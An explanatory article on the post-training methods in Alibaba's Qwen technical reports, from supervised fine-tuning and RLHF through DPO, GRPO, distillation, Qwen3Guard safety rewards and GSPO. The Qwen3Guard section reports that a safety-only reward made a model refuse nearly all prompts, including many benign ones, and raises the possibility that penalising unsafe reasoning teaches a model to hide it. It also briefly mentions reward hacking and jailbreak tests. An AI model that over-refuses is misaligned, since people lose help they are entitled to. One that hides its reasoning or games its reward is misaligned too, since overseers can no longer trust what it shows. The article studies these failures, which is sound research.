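# Qwen post-training and alignment methods in Alibaba's technical reports

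## From the first Qwen report to Qwen2.5: fine-tuning, reward models and preference training

Qwen is a family of large language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The name is short for *Qianwen*, Chinese for "thousands of prompts". Alibaba's Qwen team has released many of the models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. From 2023 to 2025, the team also published a technical report with each main generation. Technical reports describe a model's design, training data, training procedure and test scores, but the developer decides what to include, and outsiders rarely have the data to repeat the training.

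Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The first Qwen models were pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives a model knowledge and fluency, but it does not produce an assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai et al., 2023) describes pretrained models as unsuitable for most assistant work. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which a developer wants the model to know about but not to assert in half of its answers. Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it is meant to make a model follow instructions, reason and behave as its developer wants.

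In May 2025, the Qwen team replaced its 2023 and 2024 recipes with the four-stage pipeline described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and it has since released newer models. The components of the earlier recipes are still in use, and the later methods are hard to understand without knowing them.

### Qwen (2023): imitation, then a reward model

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses to prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the data are now conversations. Bai and colleagues counted only the assistant's tokens in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They masked out the user's words and the system message (the standing instructions that open a conversation), so the model learned to write replies and not to imitate users.

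Annotators wrote conversations in a natural, human style. The team left out data in fixed prompt templates because it thought they might limit how well the model generalized. It also added annotated examples on violence, bias and pornography. It marked the start and end of each turn with special tokens, using OpenAI's ChatML format. These tokens never occur in pretraining text, so the model cannot confuse them with ordinary words, as it might with a plain label such as "human:".

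Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 sequences, each up to 2,048 tokens long, or about 512,000 sequences counting repeats. The report does not give the number of distinct examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁶, 150 times lower than in pretraining.

Bai and colleagues warn that SFT can overfit and may restrict generalization and creativity. It also depends on someone producing a good answer for the model to copy, while people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

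The team built its reward model from a pretrained Qwen model of the same size as the one it wanted to train, adding a layer that outputs a single score at the end of a response. It trained the reward model first on a very large set of response pairs, each labeled with a preference, and then on pairs with better annotations. For the second round, the team sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags to balance variety and difficulty, and sampled responses from Qwen models of several sizes. Annotators scored the responses, and the team used the scores to form the pairs.

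The report has no formula for the loss. Rafailov and colleagues set out the standard one:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ the reward model's score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference, a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

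The second round of training raised the reward model's accuracy on the team's own test comparisons from 62.7% to 74.8%, but lowered its accuracy on an Anthropic helpfulness dataset from 76.5% to 74.0%. The tuning thus brought the model closer to the judgments of Alibaba's annotators, though it still disagreed with them on about one pair in four.

This imperfection is one reason why RLHF does not simply maximize the score. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

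$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this change. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04.

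They optimized the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs four models at once: policy, reference, reward model and value model. The policy writes two responses to each query and the reward model scores them. The value model estimates how much reward to expect at each point, and the difference between actual and expected reward determines the advantage $A_t$ of each token. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, contains the core term that PPO maximizes:

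$$\min\big[\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

In this notation, $q$ is the query and $o_t$ is the token at position $t$. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it. This ratio corrects for changes in the policy since the responses were sampled. The clip limits each update because the objective stops increasing once a favorable change moves the ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

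For stability, the team trained the value model alone for 50 steps before updating the policy. It also mixed further pretraining into the PPO updates to counter the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that often comes with preference training. The share of pretraining had to be large enough to reduce this loss noticeably without holding back alignment.

To see whether RLHF had helped, three annotators ranked the models' answers to 300 Chinese instructions. The 14-billion-parameter model with RLHF clearly beat the SFT version but remained behind GPT-4. These rankings call for some caution because the annotators may have partly rewarded length, although the evidence for this is a single printed example. Asked what institution preceded Peking University, GPT-4 gave the correct name in one sentence and received a rating of 955, while the RLHF model gave the same name inside a long paragraph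 of history and received 1,090.

### Qwen2 (2024): automated data and DPO

In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) aimed to minimize human labeling and produced most of their data with automated methods. Annotators still did some of the work. Qwen models made a selected set of instructions harder by adding constraints, and annotators then ranked responses to them. The best response became an SFT example, and the rankings supplied preference pairs.

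For mathematics, a model generated several solutions to each problem. The team used rejection sampling to keep those that reached the right answer through reasoning the model also rated as sound, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones as preference data. For code, models wrote both solutions and test cases, and the team ran the tests to separate good programs from bad. The team also used automatic checks for instructions with verifiable constraints, such as a length limit, by having a model write a small Python function to test whether a response complied. For literary writing, the team took good public-domain works and had a model write instructions that the works could be responses to.

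For safety and values, the team used "constitutional feedback", an idea from Anthropic. They compiled principles to follow and principles to avoid, then had a model write responses that obeyed or broke them, which produced pairs without any human ranking. This method is less reliable than the others because the label on a response comes from what the model was told to write, whereas a wrong sum or a failing program can be detected by checking. The report does not include the principles.

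The resulting SFT set had more than 500,000 examples. The team trained on it for two epochs, with sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, 16 times the length used for the first Qwen.

For the preference stage, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) took the place of PPO. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. This removes a weak point, since a poorly trained reward model can do great harm to the policy, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Rafailov and colleagues derived the method from the penalized objective above. The policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

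$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it cheaply. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains contains nothing but the policy and the reference:

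$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\big]$$

$$d_w = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big), \qquad d_l = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The logarithm $d_w$ measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and $d_l$ does the same for the rejected one. Multiplying each by $\beta$ gives an implicit reward, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability, as in a reward model. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of $y_w$ and halved that of $y_l$. The difference is then about 0.14 and the loss only falls to 0.63, so a small $\beta$ leaves room for large changes. The drift penalty still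 enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, most strongly on pairs that the implicit rewards put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

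Qwen2 used DPO in two stages. The offline stage trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online stage, the current policy generated several responses to each prompt, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The online stage therefore used a reward model, as PPO had, but only to select pairs, and it did not need PPO's value model.

Online training gives the policy feedback on the responses it currently produces. Yang and colleagues do not compare their model with and without the online stage, but *Humanline* (2025) compares offline and online DPO on a model from another family, Google's Gemma2-27B. Offline DPO achieved length-adjusted win rates of 48.6% and 56.6% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2, depending on which model had written the training responses, while online DPO reached 66.5%. A modified objective raised offline training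 on the better of the two datasets to 67.5%, so a similar gain is possible without fresh responses. The Qwen2 report does not give its value of $\beta$ or its number of pairs.

The Qwen2 Technical Report includes a safety test that meas, in several languages, how often models gave harmful responses to prompts likely to get around their refusals (jailbreaking). Qwen2-72B-Instruct's rates were 0% on illegal behavior, 2.4% on fraud, 2.5% on privacy and 22.9% on pornography, compared with 0%, 3.4%, 3.4% and 23.6% for GPT-4. The report doesn't give the number of prompts, so differences of a percentage point or less are weak evidence that one model is safer.

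Qwen2 also brought a change of architecture that matters for later training. Four of its five models are dense: every token passes through the whole network. The fifth is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. For a token's internal representation $\mathbf{x}$, the router $G$ computes probabilities $\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(G(\mathbf{x}))$, and the layer adds up the outputs of the $k$ most probable experts, weighted by those probabilities:

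$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{top}_k(\mathbf{p})} \mathbf{p}_i\, E_i(\mathbf{x})$$

In Qwen2's version, the router picks 8 of 64 experts in each layer, and 8 more experts process every token. The model has 57 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion per token, so it takes less compute to run than a dense model of the same size.

### Qwen2.5 (December 2024): checkable tasks first, judgment second

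The Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes an SFT set of more than one million examples. The number of passes, the sequence length and the learning rates are the same as for Qwen2, so the change at this stage was in the data. Responses after post-training were often under 2,000 tokens, so the team took long texts from the pretraining data and generated queries that those texts could answer, to train the model to write longer responses. It also added 70,000 new logic queries, and hundreds of system prompts to make the model's behavior less sensitive to how a system prompt is worded. A critic model and a group of cooperating AI agents then scored the responses, and the team kept only those that every scorer rated flawless.

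After SFT, the team divided preference training by type of task. It used offline DPO for mathematics, code, logic and instruction following, where reward models evaluate answers badly but a verifier can check them by comparing final answers or running tests. The SFT model generated new responses, and those that passed the checks became positive examples while the rest became negative ones. Human and automated reviewers then checked the data again. The team trained for a single pass on the resulting set of about 150,000 pairs.

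Everything that calls for judgment went to an online stage with a reward model. Labelers, both human and automated, compared responses by six criteria:

- truthfulness: the response is accurate and faithful to the context and instructions;
- helpfulness: it deals with the query, follows instructions and is useful, positive and engaging;
- conciseness: it is not needlessly long;
- relevance: every part bears on the query and the conversation;
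- harmlessness: it avoids content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behavior;
- debiasing: it is free of bias, including on gender, race, nationality and politics.

Conciseness is a sensible addition, since the 2023 winner was long-winded. But harmlessness can conflict with helpfulness, and the report gives no rule for weighing the two. The reward model has to combine all six criteria into one score, which cannot show whether a response did well because it was useful or because it was safe.

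The online algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the value model has to make an estimate at every token. GRPO does without it. For each query the policy writes a group of responses, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

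$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in it shares that value. Take four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the two good responses more likely and the two bad ones less likely. With rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the lone success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58: a rare success counts for more.

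This formula has two weaknesses. If all the rewards are equal, the group provides no information, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later paper on training for mathematics, keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. And because the formula divides by the spread, rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 also give +1, +1, −1 and −1. A difference that may be noise in the reward model then affects training as much as the difference between right and wrong answers. The Qwen team's ordering of queries helps with both problems because it prioritized queries whose responses varied most in score.

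The team sampled 8 responses per query and used a batch of 2,048 responses, or 256 queries. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a drift penalty of 0.04, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The Qwen2.5 report doesn't give a GRPO formula or a penalty coefficient. GRPO keeps PPO's token-by-token importance ratio, which the Qwen team later criticized when it proposed GSPO to replace GRPO.

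From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the post-trained 72-billion-parameter model improved from 48.1 to 81.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, and from 77.6 to 84.1 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from post-training, because the pretraining data also grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens.

The most useful finding in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* is that benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to the quality of a reward model. Developers usually judge reward models by how often they agree with recorded preferences on public benchmarks. When the team compared its own reward model with three competitors, the ranking changed with the benchmark. A Llama-based model from Nvidia led on Reward Bench, Athene led on RMB, and Qwen's led on a set of Chinese preferences. The team warns that tuning a reward model for one benchmark can make it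 worse on others. In repeated experiments, a higher benchmark score also did not reliably lead to a better model after reinforcement learning, but the report gives no figures for these experiments, so readers cannot tell how weak the link is.

The Qwen2.5 report gives little evidence of how harmless the finished assistant is. On RMB's pairs that test harmlessness, Qwen's reward model chose correctly 73.9% of the time, against 80.8% for Athene. But the team found that such scores are a poor guide to how the finished assistant behaves, and the report has no equivalent of Qwen2's test of harmful responses.

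## Qwen3: reasoning, general and safety training

Qwen models up to Qwen2.5 usually answered directly. Qwen3, which Alibaba released in spring 2025, can first write out a long chain of reasoning, and much of its post-training is meant to produce or control that reasoning. The family has eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Its two flagships are the dense Qwen3-32B and the MoE model Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 22 billion parameters per token. Both went through the four post-training stages that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes, while the other six learned from larger models.

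### Learning to reason (stages 1 and 2)

The first stage is SFT on long reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or test cases. It then used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove problems that were hard to check automatically, such as questions with several parts. The team also removed problems that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could solve without step-by-step reasoning, since these might have taught the new model to guess.

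QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, wrote several candidate solutions to each remaining problem. Where it kept failing, human annotators assessed the accuracy of its responses. For problems that it solved at least once, the team discarded responses that:

- reached a wrong final answer;
- contained a lot of repetition;
- clearly guessed, without adequate reasoning;
- had a summary that did not match the reasoning;
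- mixed languages or shifted style inappropriately;
- looked too much like possible validation problems.

The team trained on only a selected subset of the remaining data, and it recommends using as few examples and training steps as possible at this stage. This stage is meant to teach the model basic reasoning patterns and leave improvement to reinforcement learning. Too much imitation could tie the model to QwQ-32B's patterns and leave less variety for reinforcement learning to build on. The report does not give the size of the subset, so other laboratories could not replicate this choice exactly.

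For the second stage, the team chose problems that it had not used in the first, that the model could learn from, that were as hard as possible, and that covered many subfields. This produced 3,995 problems, each paired with a verifier. That is far fewer than the 150,000 preference pairs of Qwen2.5, but each problem can be used many times because the model writes new solutions on each pass. Difficulty matters because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves.

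The team found that large batches, many responses per problem, and off-policy training all helped. Off-policy training reuses responses from a slightly older version of the model to get more updates from each batch. The team also kept the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, steady or slowly rising. If entropy collapses, the model writes nearly the same solution every time and stops finding better ones. The report does not explain how the team controlled entropy, and it omits the batch size and the number of responses per problem.

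Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B improved from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, which is equivalent to solving four or five more problems. The team did not have to adjust settings by hand during the run. In its launch post, Qwen describes the rewards at this stage as rule-based, so training favored reasoning that led to correct answers, whether or not each step was sound.

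### Two modes in one model (stage 3)

Long reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute, and many questions do not need it. The third stage therefore added a non-thinking mode, again through SFT. For the thinking examples, the team had the stage 2 model solve the stage 1 problems and kept its good solutions. Training the model on its own solutions made the fine-tuning less likely to damage what it had just learned. The non-thinking examples covered code, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, role-play and other tasks, and the team assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists. The team also increased the share of translation tasks to help with languages that have little training data.

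Users switch modes with a short text flag in their message or in the system message. If a conversation contains several flags, the model follows the latest one. In non-thinking examples, the response begins with an empty reasoning block, which keeps the format the same in both modes. This also lets developers turn reasoning off by inserting the empty block themselves, so that the model continues with the answer.

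How much thinking helps depends on the task. The finished Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 85.7 on AIME'24 with thinking and 40.1 without it. On Arena-Hard's chat prompts, it scored 95.6 with thinking and 96.1 without it.

As a side effect of training on both modes, the model can answer from incomplete reasoning, although the team never trained it to do so. Users can therefore limit the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the system inserts an instruction to answer immediately. Scores rose smoothly with the limit on the four benchmarks the team tried.

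In July 2025, Alibaba announced that it would drop the combined design and train thinking and non-thinking models separately to get the best quality from each, the technology news site ActuIA reported. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal of the April release. One of the later models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, has no mode switch, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

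### General reinforcement learning (stage 4)

The fourth stage extended reinforcement learning to more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Some trained the model to follow instructions about content, length or structure, and others to follow formatting rules, including those for the mode flags. For open-ended questions, the team aimed for helpfulness, engagement and style. In agent tasks, the model called tools over many turns and got feedback from a real environment. Specialized tasks included answering from retrieved documents without making things up.

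The rewards came from three sources. The team used rules where they could check the response, because a well-designed rule is precise and leaves little room for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). For other tasks that had a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the response against it, which avoids rejecting a correct response that is worded differently. For everything else, the team trained a reward model on human preferences. Such a model can score almost any response, but it has the weaknesses the team had already found in its Qwen2.5 reward models.

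Safety is missing from this list of tasks. For Qwen2.5, labelers compared responses by harmlessness and bias, among other criteria, but the account of Qwen3's general training mentions neither. Qwen's launch post says the stage was also meant to "correct undesired behaviors", but doesn't name any. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does list safety among the labels the team used to filter and mix pretraining data. Qwen3-8B refused 98.3% of plainly harmful requests in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), so there was probably some safety training that the report leaves out.

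### What the later stages cost

The team tested Qwen3-32B after the second, third and fourth stages. These are some of its scores in thinking mode. CounterFactQA and ToolUse are the team's own benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | difficult chat prompts | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | instruction following | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
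| CounterFactQA | spotting false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | calling tools correctly | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | general knowledge | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME'24 | competition mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The model improved most on the kinds of tasks that the later stages trained. It also switched modes much more reliably, with its score on a test of that ability rising from 88.7 after the third stage to 98.9 after the fourth. Over the two stages together, it lost 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in programming. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and it accepted the loss for the sake of versatility.

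This looks like the "alignment tax" that the team had tried to limit in the first Qwen, but general reinforcement learning accounts for only part of it. Most of the loss on AIME'24 came in stage 3, when the team added the second mode. In stage 4, the AIME'24 score fell by another half a point and programming fell by 1.5 points, while non-thinking GPQA-Diamond rose from 50.4 to 54.6. The larger flagship may not have lost any performance in mathematics. It scored 85.1 on AIME'24 at the end of stage 2 and 85.7 when finished, although the two measurements may not be strictly comparable. Differences this small could also be partly chance, since there was only one model and no repeated runs. On this evidence, training for instructions, tools and human preferences reduces mathematics and programming performance only slightly. The table has no safety benchmark, so it cannot show how much performance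 a model loses when it is trained to handle harmful requests well.

### Small models learn from a teacher

The four stages take a lot of compute, and the team did not repeat them for the six smaller models. Five of these have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the sixth is an MoE model with 30 billion. The team trained them through distillation, in which a smaller student model is trained to imitate a larger teacher.

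In the first phase, the student trains on responses that teachers wrote in both modes. This is ordinary imitation, and it has a known weakness: the student sees only the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. The second phase is on-policy, meaning that the student writes the responses. At each position, the teacher (Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B) gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The report gives no formula, but a common version of the loss is

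$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\Big]$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The KL divergence is the same measure that keeps a policy close to its reference in RLHF, except that here it pulls the student towards a better model.

The team compared this method with reinforcement learning by taking one 8-billion-parameter student after the first phase and training it further with each method separately, using only mathematics and code problems. Pass@64, in parentheses, is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

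| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | not given |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing time, probably because it provides more feedback. A verifier gives one verdict on a solution that may run to thousands of tokens, whereas a teacher gives a full set of probabilities at every token. The team also concludes that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve, because pass@64 rose only with distillation. That evidence is weak, since each AIME set has 30 problems and the increase is one problem per set.

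The report also states that distillation needs a tenth of the GPU hours of the whole four-stage method. That figure comes from preliminary experiments, about which the report gives no details. The published comparison covers a single round of reinforcement learning, and both figures leave out the GPU hours used to train the teacher.

Most Qwen3 models therefore learn their behavior from a teacher, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes the same about their two modes. The rewards of stage 4 reached these models only indirectly, through the teacher. Some of the teacher's behavior transfers very well. In thinking mode, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 85.4 on IFEval and 91.7 on Arena-Hard, against 85.0 and 93.8 for Qwen3-32B, but the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 76.6 on Arena-Hard. The report has no such comparison for safety. A student might copy its teacher's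 refusals only on the kinds of prompts used in distillation, which the team does not describe.

Alibaba kept using the method. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for a model that also handles images and sound. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team also trained the student vision models with reinforcement learning after distillation.

### Qwen3Guard: safety as a reward

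The Qwen team's most detailed account of safety training is in a separate report. Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, present a family of classifiers, made by fine-tuning Qwen3 models, that label both prompts and responses. The labels are safe, unsafe and controversial, which is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on an application's rules. The classifier also assigns a category of harm:

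- violence;
- non-violent illegal acts;
- sexual content;
- personal information;
- suicide and self-harm;
- unethical acts;
- politically sensitive topics;
- copyright violation;
- jailbreaking (prompts only).

For responses, it also records whether the model refused.

The training set had more than 1.19 million examples, and Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabeled data. To find controversial cases, the team split the data in half, trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half, and applied them to the other half. The team labeled an example controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. The label therefore marks texts near the classifiers' decision boundary, which are not necessarily the texts people disagree about.

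Any such classifier reflects its developer's policy on what counts as harmful. The report defines the political category as spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the team's own Chinese test of political prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best competitor, PolyGuard, scored 48.3. On a translated public safety test, they scored almost the same, 88.0 and 87.2, so the gap on political prompts probably comes from different policies. A model trained with Qwen3Guard's verdicts would learn its policy too.

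The team tested the classifier as a source of rewards by training Qwen3-4B, one of the distilled models, with GSPO. It took harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of plain and disguised ones, and had the model write eight responses to each. It dropped requests whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, which left 13,700 training examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

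The simpler of two rewards considered only safety. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $t$ and response $y$, it was

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \text{ and } y \text{ are both safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with controversial text counting as not safe. The second, hybrid reward added a helpfulness score $h(x,y)$ from another model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h(x,y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,h(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

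If the helpfulness score is 2 in each case, a safe answer earns 2, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10. Refusing is better than giving an unsafe answer, but the model does best by writing a safe, useful one.

The team tested the model on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. A large Qwen3 model and WildGuard, an independent classifier, judged the responses. The team did not use Qwen3Guard as a judge because the model being tested might have learned to exploit its errors. All figures except the Arena-Hard-v2 win rate and the GPQA score are percentages of responses.

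| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3 judge) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard-v2 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
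| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

With the safety-only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. A refusal is always safe, so it always earns the full reward, and a helpful answer can't earn more. The training prompts were also all harmful, so training included no requests that the model should have answered. The refusal rate combines harmful and benign prompts, but over-refusal still appears severe. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, 96.6% is about 2,135 refusals. Only 2,000 of the prompts were harmful, so the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones.

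The hybrid reward reduced refusals to about 5% or 6% and still made the model much safer. In the report's example, a user asks how to make a grandmother's fatal fall look like an accident, supposedly for a thriller. The original model described a mechanism for the staircase and a cover-up. After training, it gave advice on motive, ambiguity and consequences instead. However, WildGuard rated 98.1% of the non-thinking responses safe, while the Qwen3 judge rated only 86.5% safe, so the share of unsafe responses could be about 2% or over 13%.

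The hybrid model also lost 4.7 points on GPQA in thinking mode, more than Qwen3-32B lost on any benchmark in the stage-by-stage table. Both rewards also penalize unsafe reasoning. This might teach a model to stop writing out such reasoning without changing how it behaves, a possibility the team did not test.

The classifier can also be used during generation, without retraining the model. A streaming version checks each token as the model writes it, and the team combined it with a system that goes back and tries again when a response turns unsafe. This raised Qwen3-4B's safety rate in non-thinking mode to 85.7% according to the Qwen3 judge, almost the same as with the hybrid reward. In thinking mode, the rate reached only 72.0%.

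None of these sources shows that Alibaba trained its main Qwen models with this reward. Alibaba could not have used it for the original Qwen3 models, because it built Qwen3Guard from them. Qwen released the hybrid version on September 30, 2025 as a separate model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. The announcement in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3Guard* recommends the classifier for filtering data and supplying rewards, but names no main model trained with it. The ordinary Qwen3-4B download is still the version that the stricter judge rated safe less than half the time.

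## GSPO: reinforcement learning on whole responses

The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B-SafeRL with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), an algorithm it had introduced in July 2025 to replace GRPO. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) reports that GRPO is unstable on very large models and that performance can collapse permanently. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, retuning the clipping ranges, allowing longer responses and changing the queries all failed to rescue a collapsed run. Like GRPO, GSPO compares each response with others for the same prompt, but it handles responses written by an older version of the model differently.

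### Learning from slightly old responses

Developers generate responses in large batches to keep their hardware busy. They then split each batch into mini-batches and update the model after each one. With four mini-batches, the model has already been updated three times when it trains on the last one, but all the responses come from the version before the first update.

Importance sampling is the standard correction for this mismatch. It estimates an average under a new distribution from samples of an old one by weighting each sample:

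$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z)}\,f(z)\right]$$

Suppose the old model chose between tokens A and B with equal probability, and the new model would choose A with probability 0.8. Each A then gets a weight of 1.6 and each B a weight of 0.4. Over many samples, A makes up half of the draws, so its weighted share is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which matches the new model's probability. From a single draw, the estimate of A's share is either 1.6 or 0.

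GRPO applies such a weight, called the importance ratio, to every token. Because each token follows a different text, a batch usually holds only one sample from each next-token distribution. Zheng and colleagues argue that a ratio based on one sample cannot correct the mismatch and instead adds noise, which builds up over long responses.

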